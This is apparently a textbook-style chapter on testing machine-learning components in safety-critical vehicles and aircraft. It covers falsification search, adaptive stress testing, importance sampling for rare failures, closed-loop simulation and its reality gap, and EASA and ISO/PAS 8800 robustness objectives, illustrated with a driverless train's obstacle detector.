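A pass/fail oracle gives a search very little to go on. If a thousand tests all pass, nothing in the results shows which of them came close to failing. Engineers therefore replace the verdict with a number that measures the margin. For the requirement "always keep more than d metres away", the margin score is

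score = minimum over time of (distance − d).

Suppose a vehicle records distances of 12, 7 and 3.5 metres from an obstacle, and d is 2 metres. The differences are 10, 5 and 1.5 metres, so the score is the smallest, 1.5 metres. The score is positive if the vehicle met the requirement and negative if it came too close. Researchers call this score "robustness", but it is only the margin in one test, which is not what the National Academies committee meant by the word.

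Suppose the train must stop more than 2 metres short of any obstacle. The score could be the distance between the stopped train and the obstacle, minus those 2 metres. The train needs about 110 metres to stop from 40 km/h. With a clean lens, the detector reports a fallen tree at 118 metres, so the train stops 8 metres short and the score is 6. With some dirt on the lens, it reports the tree at 113 metres, so the train stops 3 metres short and the score is 1. Both tests pass, but the score fell when dirt was added, so a dirtier lens is worth trying next. If the detector then reports the tree only at 111 metres, the train stops 1 metre short and the score is −1, which is a failure.

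Longer requirements are scored in the same way. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the smaller of their scores. If a condition must hold at least once in a given period, such as the train stopping within 30 seconds, the score is the condition's largest value over that period. However, a speed margin in kilometres per hour and a distance margin in metres are not comparable, and whichever produces smaller numbers tends to determine the result when they are combined. Testers have to rescale them or use a search method that handles them separately.

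### Falsification

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure is called falsification. It involves choosing a starting state and a sequence of inputs to minimize the margin score, and stopping once the score drops below zero.

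The search usually treats the system as a black box. It proposes an input, runs the simulation and uses the scores so far to propose the next input. Methods that follow a smooth slope downhill do badly because the score is a minimum over time, so it changes abruptly when a different moment becomes the worst one. Some tools therefore use simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck at a local minimum. Others fit a fast approximate model to earlier runs and search it for promising inputs.

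In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) used a language model to propose the inputs. In one test problem, a simulated car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input has seven numbers for the throttle over time and three for the brake. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 in those 20 seconds and a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2, which is a failure.

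They compared their tool with the results of a 2025 competition in which each tool had ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. To save money, they limited their own tool to 100 simulations per run. Four of the 21 requirements show how different the results can be. FReaK did best of the competition tools on these four. The averages count only runs that found a failure.

| Requirement | Random inputs | FReaK | Language model |
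|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed limit (AT1) | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10, average 4.8 simulations | 10 of 10, average 1.0 |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 10 of 10, average 38.6 | 10 of 10, average 2.0 | 1 of 10, after 97 |
| Neural-network controller (NNx) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, average 192.3 | 10 of 10, average 1.0 |
| Steam condenser with neural-network controller (SC) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, average 45.1 | 0 of 10 |

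The language model succeeded at once on the car because the inputs had names, and full throttle is an obvious thing to try for anyone who knows what a throttle does. It ranked first, or tied for first, on 14 of the 21 requirements, but on the NN requirement it did far worse than random inputs. The limit of 100 simulations doesn't explain this, since random inputs needed only about 39 on average. The input names may have given no useful hint there.

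Kim and colleagues ran a larger search on Baidu Apollo's planner. They started from traffic situations that the planner's code distinguishes, varied the behaviour of the other vehicles, and kept the variants that scored as most dangerous. In 20,635 simulated tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they sorted into 156 distinct cases and then traced to 15 root causes. Searches of this kind typically find many failures but few separate problems. Because the search favoured dangerous situations, the 2.5% rate of hazardous behaviours in these tests does not show how often the planner fails in ordinary driving.

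The team patched the code for four of the root causes, and those failures disappeared. They could do this because the planner is largely ordinary software, organised in stages. After retraining a learning component, developers would have to repeat the whole search.

### Adaptive stress testing

Wiesbrock argues that one failed test does not make a learning component unacceptable. The same is true of a whole vehicle, because another car can swerve into its lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid every such crash. A list of possible failures is therefore more useful if it also shows which are likely.

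Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game against the system in which an opponent chooses a disturbance at each time step, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. A model of the environment gives the probability p(xₜ | sₜ) of disturbance xₜ in the current state sₜ. The opponent tries to reach a failure while making the product of these probabilities as large as possible.

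Suppose one path to a collision needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, which gives a product of 0.001. Another needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.01 and two with a probability of 0.5 each, which gives 0.0025. The second path is more likely even though it contains the rarest single disturbance.

The opponent learns by trial and error, using a reward in three parts. It receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. It receives a bonus if the run ends in failure. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty that grows with the system's distance from failure, which guides it towards near misses. Lee and colleagues used a tree search to choose which disturbances to try. The search returns often to promising sequences and occasionally explores neglected ones.

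The researchers used the search to test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers had computed the system's logic from a model of encounters rather than training it on examples, but the search needs no access to a system's internals and would work the same way on a neural network. The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With two aircraft and up to 2,000 simulated flights from each of 100 realistic starting positions, the search found near-collisions from 18 positions. With three aircraft and up to 1,000 flights per position, it found them from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation found none when given the same computing time as the search.

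Many of the failures were far-fetched, such as those in which the pilot steered hard against the system's advice before obeying it. But the three-aircraft search found a real design problem. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave all of them the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it, which is good evidence that the method finds faults that matter.

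Lee and colleagues also combined the method with differential testing to look for flights in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not. They searched 2,700 starting positions with 3,000 iterations each and kept the ten best paths from every search. They found 28 near-collisions in which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 in which only TCAS failed. The difference agrees with large random simulations in which ACAS X was the safer system.

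Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. They obtained a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search. The search also takes a long time when each simulation is slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched a crude, fast simulator first, then adapted the failures they found to the detailed one.

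Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. The bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, which no limited search can guarantee. It also applies to each failure path separately, so estimating the total risk takes a different method. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million, a thousand other paths at one in two million each would add up to one in two thousand.

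### Estimating how often failures happen

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw inputs at random, in the proportions expected in use, and count the failures. If the true failure probability is P and there are N runs, the standard error of the estimate relative to P is

√((1 − P) / (N × P)).

Estimating a failure probability P with a relative standard error of 10% takes N = (1 − P) / (0.01 × P) independent simulation runs, or about 100 / P when P is small. A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ therefore needs about 10⁸ runs, which would produce about 100 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 10. At one run per second, this would take more than three years. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% would need almost four times as many runs. The simulation researcher L'Ecuyer gives the example of a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, which needs about 10¹² runs.

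Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) × the sum, over all runs that failed, of p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Each run has weight p/q, so a failure on an input that is a thousand times more common in the test than in use counts as one thousandth of a failure.

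Suppose one run in 10,000 has a person lying on the track in thick fog, and the detector fails in 1% of those runs and in no others. The true failure rate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. The tester draws this situation in half of all runs, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 contain the situation and about 100 of those fail. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true rate. Its relative standard error is again about 10%, but the tester needed only 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

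The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the basic condition that q must be able to produce every input that leads to failure. In practice, this is not enough if q produces some of those inputs too rarely. For example, the detector might also fail in 1% of runs where a fallen tree lies in front of a low sun. If this situation occurs in one run out of 1,000, the true total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who doesn't suspect the problem might use a q that produces the situation only once in 100,000 runs. The chance of seeing such a failure in 20,000 runs is then only about 0.2%. The tester will almost always report 10⁻⁶, one-eleventh of the true value, with a misleadingly small standard error.

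If the failure does turn up, its weight is 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100, and that one run raises the estimate to about 0.005, more than 400 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage can ruin an estimate even when the test produces many failures, because they may be the wrong ones. Reijsbergen, in a thesis on highly reliable systems, warns that a badly chosen q can even make the variance of the estimate infinite.

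A sensible approach is to run falsification and adaptive stress testing first, build q around the different failures they find, and still draw a share of the inputs at random from ordinary use. In the example, if a tenth of the runs came from ordinary use, the tree in front of the sun would appear on average at least once in 10,000 runs, and no such failure could have a weight above 10. One such failure in 20,000 runs would still raise the estimate to about 0.0005, roughly 45 times too high, but that is a tenth of the earlier jump, and the tester could then draw that situation more often and repeat the test. The tester also needs an accurate p. If fog with a person on the track is five times as common as in the records, the estimate will be five times too low however many runs go into it.

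### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures can be weak evidence that a system is safe. In the competition's steam condenser problem, random inputs produced no failure in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, and the language model found none in ten runs of 100. A team using only those two methods might have declared the controller safe. FReaK found a failure in every run, after an average of 45 simulations.

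Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty with the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near-collision. They could not tell from their results whether a near-collision was impossible from those starting positions or the search had missed one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the space of failures, so even a search that has found many failures may have missed a whole type.

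A search that finds no failures shows that the component passed the tests that were run, as judged by the test oracle. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the search selects inputs by score rather than in proportion to how often they occur in use. Estimating a rate requires random samples from the conditions of use, or samples weighted to correct for how they were selected. Ruling out failures requires a proof.

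Testers can also use mutation analysis to check the search, by running it with the same budget on copies of the detector with deliberately planted faults. If the search misses these faults, finding no failures in the real detector is very weak evidence that it has none. If the search finds a dozen faults of different kinds, the team has some reason to think it would have found similar ones in the real detector. The test report should therefore include the budget, the input ranges, the score and the planted faults that the search missed.

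## Testing in simulation and inside the whole system

Developers usually test a learning component in four stages, starting with recorded data and ending with supervised trials of the complete system. Each stage includes more of the real system than the one before and can reveal new kinds of fault, but each test costs more. For the obstacle detector on the driverless train, the stages might look like this:

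| Stage | Set-up | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Detector runs on labelled images from earlier journeys | Missed obstacles, false alarms, difficult conditions | Labelling |
| Closed-loop simulation | Detector and braking software drive a simulated train | Late braking, errors that build up over time | Building and checking the simulator, then minutes per run |
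| Real hardware with simulated inputs | The train's own computer or brakes respond to simulated images | Slow processing, delays, real brake behaviour | Equipment, and tests that run no faster than real time |
| Supervised field trials | A real train runs on a closed line with a driver ready to brake | Dirt, glare, vibration and anything else the simulator lacks | Line closures, staff and some danger |

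In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs affect the inputs it receives next. If the simulated train brakes, for example, the next image shows the obstacle from farther away than if the train had not braked. A test on recorded data is open-loop, because the images stay the same whatever the detector reports. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports that practitioners use open-loop tests mainly for single components and closed-loop tests for the whole system. Most run closed-loop tests in a simulator before testing on the road, because physical tests are expensive and complex.

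Engineers call the second stage "software-in-the-loop" and the third "hardware-in-the-loop" or "vehicle-in-the-loop". Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and warn that these labels do not specify which parts of a test are real. A useful test report therefore states whether each part is real or simulated: the surroundings, the other road users, the sensor data, the vehicle's estimate of its position, the brakes and steering, and the computer.

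### One missed frame and ten in a row

Suppose the detector processes ten frames per second. At 40 km/h, the train moves 1.1 metres between frames. The train needs about 110 metres to stop, and the detector should find obstacles from 120 metres. If the detector misses a fallen tree only in the first frame, braking starts 1.1 metres later and the train still stops in time. If it misses the tree in the first ten frames, it reports the tree at 109 metres, which is too late for the train to avoid hitting it.

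An error rate on single images doesn't show whether misses are scattered or clustered. For example, two detectors might each find the obstacle in 95% of frames. If the first misses frames at random, its chance of missing ten given frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the second misses only fallen birches, but misses them in every frame, and they make up one obstacle in twenty, its train will hit one obstacle in twenty. Real misses tend to cluster, because consecutive frames look almost the same and whatever hides an obstacle in one usually hides it in the next.

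The effect of false alarms also depends on the braking software. A detector that wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of frames does so six times a minute. If the software waits for three detections in a row, and the false alarms are independent, the train brakes unnecessarily only about once in 28 hours. But waiting for two more frames uses up 2.2 metres of the 10-metre margin, and a shadow that looks like a person for a full second will still stop the train. Testers have to run the detector and the braking software together to find out whether this compromise works.

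### Steering networks that passed on recorded images

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often the two kinds of test give different results for networks that steer a car from camera images. The same team's fuller study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), covered three such networks.

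The team generated 90 scenarios in a commercial driving simulator, enough for pairwise coverage of 32 settings for the road, vehicle, weather and surroundings. In the recorded-data test, the simulated car followed the correct path, and the network passed if its average steering error was less than 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car itself and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The team chose these limits to match, since a car heading 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

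| Network | Passed both | Passed only on recorded data | Passed only in closed loop | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

Of the 194 passes on recorded data, 150 became failures in the closed-loop test, where the network steers the car. In one scenario the network's error was below 1° in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Small errors in the same direction add up in the closed-loop test because each new image shows where the network has steered the car, whereas each new recorded image shows the car back on the correct path.

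Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which the recorded-data test could replace the closed-loop test. A reliable rule would have saved a lot of time, because one simulation took up to 20–30 minutes. No rule they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

The percentages probably do not apply to better networks. These three failed 83% of their closed-loop tests, and when so many drives fail, any lenient test on recorded data will often disagree with the closed-loop result. But the build-up of small errors does not depend on how weak the networks were, and it is the main reason to test in closed loop.

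### Better scores from recorded data

Researchers have recently looked for measurements on recorded data that predict closed-loop results. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 driving models on 36 simulated routes. They calculated a closed-loop score by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Two measures that had looked promising in earlier research correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

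Their own measure reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with some of its internal connections switched off at random and checking how much the outputs varied. On a small remote-controlled car, the weighting helped in short staged tests, but on longer routes the unweighted error in steering and speed control predicted the driving score better. The 82 models were variants of one design, so the correlations could be quite different for other designs.

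How well a score on recorded data predicts closed-loop driving depends on what the score measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on two public benchmarks, a sample too small to settle the matter. The distance between a method's planned path and the human driver's path had no significant relation to closed-loop quality. A score that combined safety with progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop quality, although some methods ranked differently in the two tests. Progress alone predicted the closed-loop result better than collisions alone (0.83 against 0.45), partly because most methods already had near-perfect collision scores on recorded data.

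In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe a way to include some of the effects of a closed loop without running a full closed-loop simulation. The planner first receives a real recorded scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds. It then has to drive on from nearby positions, up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, using images generated before the test. The positions closest to the end of its own path count most, so the test checks whether the planner can recover from its own small errors. Across 83 planners, scores from this method explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best test that used only the recorded scenes. The method needed a sixth of the interactions of a full closed-loop simulation.

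None of these scores replaces a closed-loop test. A test on recorded data often penalises a safe manoeuvre because the human driver chose another one, and the recorded traffic usually does not react to the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends reporting at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

### Checking the simulator against reality

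Closed-loop results depend on the simulator, so testers have to validate it too. They run matching tests in simulation and in the real world, then compare the sensor data, the vehicle's movements and the pass-or-fail results.

Ul Haq and colleagues checked their simulated images by matching 92 simulated drives to stretches of real video with similar steering. For two of the networks, the average steering error on the real and simulated images differed by less than 2.5° in over 95% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, the difference was that small in only 66.3% of pairs, and in all the others its error was larger on the simulated images. A simulator can therefore suit one network but not another, so a team that changes its network should repeat the check.

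In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared final results for two driving systems on a small indoor car. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used a depth sensor and conventional software to find obstacles. The researchers tested each system in a simulator, on the real car with simulated sensor data, on the real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data, and on the real car with nothing simulated. The table gives the number of failed runs in the cases where the results differed.

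| System and course | Fully real | Simulator only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, same course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed real failures in the first and third rows, and reported failures in the second that did not happen in reality. When the team gave the conventional system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in both the simulator and reality, so errors in sensing had caused its real failures. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data gave the right number of failures each time. However, each group had very few runs, and the tests used a toy-sized car in a quiet room, where conditions are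 very different from those a train meets in the rain.

The simulated car also stopped in about 12% less distance than the real one. About 88 of the train's 110 metres are braking distance, so the same percentage error in a simulation of the train would understate its braking distance by more than 10 metres, which is as much as the detector's entire margin.

Making simulated images match real ones more closely is not enough to validate a simulator. In a 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better-looking images may not change the vehicle's behaviour, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure. Researchers would need to trace how a difference in the sensor data affects the vehicle's behaviour and then the test result. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the review used more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and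 safety outcomes.

UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations, recommends in its guidelines comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about conditions the comparison didn't cover. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also combines simulation with physical checks, but its procedure allows simulations in which the car perceives its surroundings perfectly, so a good result in one of them is not evidence that a camera network can detect objects in fog.

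### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Automated searches make simulator errors more troublesome because they keep returning to the conditions where the component scores worst. If a simulator drew wet rails far too shiny and the detector missed people standing in the glare, the search would produce hundreds of failures on wet rails. The team could then spend weeks retraining the detector to fix a problem that doesn't occur on real trains.

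*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that a search across several simulators was better at finding failures that did not depend on any one simulator. It recommends that teams using a single simulator at least repeat the failures in a second one. But two simulators with the same faulty model of rain will give the same wrong result. In the wet-rail example, a few photographs of a real line after rain would be a better check and would cost very little.

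Testers who repeat only the simulated failures on the real system will miss the more dangerous error, a scenario that passes in simulation but would fail in reality. To catch these errors, they also have to repeat some of the passes. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which found failures that appeared only on a physical car, suggests starting with those in which the network was most uncertain.

### Why an imperfect simulator is still useful

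Simulation lets testers repeat a dangerous scenario, such as a person lying on the track at dusk, a thousand times without putting anyone at risk. Many computers can also run tests at once. Ul Haq and colleagues needed around 350 hours for more than 700 scenarios, which ten computers could finish in a day and a half. The usual objection is that simulation is not realistic enough to support a safety decision, and the main reply is that it does not have to be realistic in every respect.

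How realistic a simulation must be depends on how the team will use the results. If the team is looking for failures, a false one wastes only the time spent checking it. If it is comparing two versions of a detector, some simulator errors will affect both about equally and so matter less. A pass or fail decision requires more accuracy, and an estimate of how often the system fails in service requires the most.

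The team can account for the simulator's measured error when deciding whether a run passes. Suppose track tests show that the simulated stopping point is wrong by up to 3 metres. A simulated run in which the train stops 40 metres short of the obstacle still passes. If the train stops 1 metre short, the result is undecided, and the team should repeat that run on the track. This reserves expensive track time for runs where it can change the decision.

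The reply is convincing for measured errors but much weaker for effects that nobody thought to model, such as ice on the lens. Repeating the same simulation will not reveal those effects, however many times it is run. Field trials are therefore still necessary, even if only a few.

### How test results enter a safety argument

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, requires developers to test AI components separately and then as part of the integrated system. Every component test needs a pass or fail criterion. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues also use as their example. The argument that the detector is safe enough has several links, and each needs its own evidence:

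1. If the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames, the car misses few enough signs overall.
2. If the detector reaches the required mean average precision, it meets the 95% requirement and the limits on false detections and position errors.
3. The detector reaches that score on the independent verification images.

Test results on images support the third link directly. To support the second, the developers have to convert image errors into metres on the road and show that the score counts any detection more than 1.2 metres out of place as an error. The first link depends on how misses are distributed over time. Hawkins explains that the car sees each sign in many frames and that the system's designers decide how many detections it needs. But the 95% requirement does not limit how many misses can occur in a row, so the developers would also need video of complete approaches to signs.

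The detector was meant to be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. It kept the required score in artificial haze up to a setting of 0.5. That setting is a parameter of the image-editing method, so the result supports the comparison with a human only if someone also works out what visibility the setting represents and how well people see signs in it. If the detector fails in fog that the car is supposed to handle, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the detector's developers to report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team might then restrict the car to thinner fog.

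In the worked case, the testers verify only the detector by itself. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to combine the components step by step, verify the result, and confirm that the safety requirements hold in the complete vehicle. For the train, that evidence would include how far from each obstacle it stops, measured over whole approaches in a validated simulator and then in fewer runs on the line.

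## Checking and proving that behaviour is stable

Tests on recorded images, in a simulator and on the track all examine one trained network on particular inputs. Developers also need to know how much the results depend on chance, such as the order of the training images or slight camera noise. If a detector finds a person in a track test but misses the same person when a few pixels change, it passed the test partly by luck.

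### EASA's four objectives

People use "robustness" for several different properties. EASA's 2024 aviation guidance gives four of them separate objectives, each with its own kind of test. The last column applies them to the driverless train's obstacle detector.

| Objective | What the tester changes | What has to hold | Test on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | Random seed, training data, labels, training settings | The resulting networks behave alike | Train it ten times and compare the results for each condition |
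| LM-12, stability of the trained model | The input, slightly | The output hardly changes | Add camera noise to images from the whole ODD |
| LM-13, robustness in adverse conditions | The input, severely or with intent to mislead | The output stays acceptable | Try snow, unfamiliar scenes and deliberately misleading images |
| LM-14, generalisation | Nothing, but the images are new | The error rate stays within a bound predicted earlier | Run the test set and compare |

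A draft ISO/IEC standard defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This definition covers LM-12 but not LM-11.

EASA is still revising this guidance. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), from the news site Aviación al Día, reports that the agency's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to the rules of each aviation domain. The draft of the next guidance, open for comment until August 2026, adds operations with no human user present and components that learn by trial and error. Applicants should check the numbering and wording of these objectives against the version EASA applies to their project.

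### Training the network again

Each training run produces a somewhat different network because the parameters start at random values and the images arrive in random order. For LM-11, EASA wants developers to analyse how much the network changes with this randomness, and with replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors and the choice of training settings.

The simplest test is to train the detector ten times, changing only the random seed. The team can then repeat this with a tenth of the images replaced, or with 1% of the labels deliberately wrong. Overall scores can hide large differences between the detectors in particular conditions. Suppose all ten find between 94.8% and 95.2% of obstacles overall, but between 82% and 96% on 500 images of people lying down at dusk. If every detector had a true rate of about 90% on such images, chance would usually produce a spread of about 4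 percentage points. A spread of 14 points means that the training process does not reliably teach the detector to recognise people lying down at dusk.

A few training runs can easily miss a problem of this kind. If one run in five produces a detector that is weak at dusk, three runs have only a 49% chance of producing at least one such detector, and ten runs have an 89% chance.

Only one of the ten networks will ever run on a train, but the other nine provide useful evidence about conditions for which the test set has few or no images. If ten networks with the same test score give different outputs for an unusual scene, the team cannot tell from the score which of them is right, and has no good reason to assume that it picked the right one. The other nine would be irrelevant if the test set covered every condition thoroughly.

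Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many different networks the team gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of a well-known image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the copies scored about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

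Heavily pixelated photographs are artificial, and the copies had similar results on some of the other difficult image sets. The team's medical example is more realistic. Networks that graded eye disease about equally well on the standard test differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. A railway could have the same problem when it replaces its cameras with a newer model.

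If the spread is large, the team should not release whichever network did best at dusk, because that would use the test set as a validation set, and it could no longer give an independent result. Adding more dusk images to the training set and repeating the ten runs is slower but addresses the cause. If the spread narrows, the team can pick one network using validation data and test it on new images.

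### Small changes to the input

For LM-12, testers keep the network fixed and change its input slightly, as a noisy sensor would. EASA wants them to do this throughout the ODD, including in ordinary cases, at the edges of the permitted ranges and at points where the output changes abruptly.

Earlier testing already produces most of the material for this check. If the team takes 20 images for each of the 1,280 combinations of conditions and applies 50 small changes to each image, it has 1.28 million images to run. The changes might include sensor noise, a shift of one pixel, slightly longer exposure and stronger image compression. A computer that processes 100 images per second finishes in under four hours. This is a form of metamorphic testing, so the changed images need no new labels.

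A stability requirement has to allow for some changes in the output. A detector that reports obstacles only up to a certain distance must switch its answer somewhere, and near that point a tiny change in the input can always flip it. An unstable answer does little harm for an obstacle at 125 metres, outside the detector's required range, but matters a great deal at 60 metres. A sensible specification therefore lists the conditions in which the answer must not flip and states how far a reported position may move in other conditions.

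Random noise is a weak test of the worst case, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, each with a weight of +w or −w, and noise moves every pixel up or down by ε at random. Most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about

ε × w × √n.

If someone instead chooses the direction for each pixel so that all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by

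ε × w × n,

which is √n times as far. A high-definition frame has about 6.2 million values, so the chosen change has about 2,500 times the effect of typical noise of the same size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but over very small changes they behave roughly like them. A detector can therefore pass a million noise tests and still fail on a change too small for a person to see.

### Adverse, unfamiliar and misleading inputs

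LM-13 covers these chosen changes, usually called adversarial inputs, as well as bad weather and inputs from outside the ODD. EASA describes adversarial cases as tests that do not come from the requirements but may affect the component's behaviour. Testers find them by working backwards through the network's calculations to see which pixel changes lower the score fastest, or by using optimisation software.

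People disagree about how much weight to give a failure on an adversarial image. Camera noise would almost never produce the exact pattern that caused it, so the failure adds very little to the accident rate in ordinary service. However, somebody could cause the failure on purpose, for example with a printed pattern beside the track. The failure may also show that the network relies on faint textures that people ignore, which could disappear in rain or after a lens change. Deliberate attacks belong mainly in the security analysis, but the possible reliance on faint textures is a good reason to look for similar failures with realistic changes to the image.

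Inputs from outside the ODD need a different pass criterion, because the detector is not required to find a person in fog thicker than it was built for. Testers instead check whether it still reports "no obstacle" with high confidence, since the rest of the system would then have no sign that the answer might be wrong.

EASA suggests retraining the network with adversarial images added to the training data to make it more robust. The team then needs new adversarial images for the next test, preferably from a different search method. Otherwise the test would mostly measure whether the network had learned to resist one particular method.

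### Comparing the error rate with a prediction

Generalisation means performing about as well on new inputs as on the data used in development. For LM-14, developers state in advance how much worse the component could perform on new data, then use the test set to check that prediction.

Statistical learning theory provides such bounds. Suppose a team compares M versions of a detector on n independent validation images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every version is at most

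validation error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With 200 versions, 20,000 images and δ = 0.05, the second term is √((5.30 + 3.00) / 40,000), or about 0.014. If the best version misclassified 3.0% of the validation images, the team can predict a true error rate of at most 4.4%. A test result of 3.6% would agree with this prediction, but 5.5% on a large test set would suggest that an assumption was wrong. For example, the test images might come from a different season, or the validation images might be neighbouring video frames and so not independent.

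The same formula is impractical for deriving a bound from the training images, although using them would be more useful because there are more of them. A network with a million 32-bit parameters is one of 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln M is about 22 million. Even with 100,000 training images, the formula allows the true error to exceed the training error by more than 1,000 percentage points. Researchers have developed much tighter bounds, but a team should check whether a component could ever fail a test based on its chosen bound. Meeting a bound that allows a 60% error rate proves nothing useful.

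EASA expects the objective to be harder to meet with unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. This is one reason it initially accepts that method only for less critical functions.

### Checking the model again on its final hardware

Engineers usually change the network slightly after it passes these tests and before it goes on the train. They remove the parts needed only for training, convert the file to another format and, as in the stop-sign example, often store the parameters less precisely. After these changes, EASA's objectives require new stability and robustness checks and a repeat of the performance tests.

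Rounding a network's parameters can change its output. Storing parameters between −1 and 1 in 255 equal steps changes each by up to 0.0039. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, the typical error in the sum is about 0.07, because most of the rounding errors cancel. In the worst case, the rounding errors all have the same sign and the sum is wrong by 3.9. Later layers can shrink or amplify these errors.

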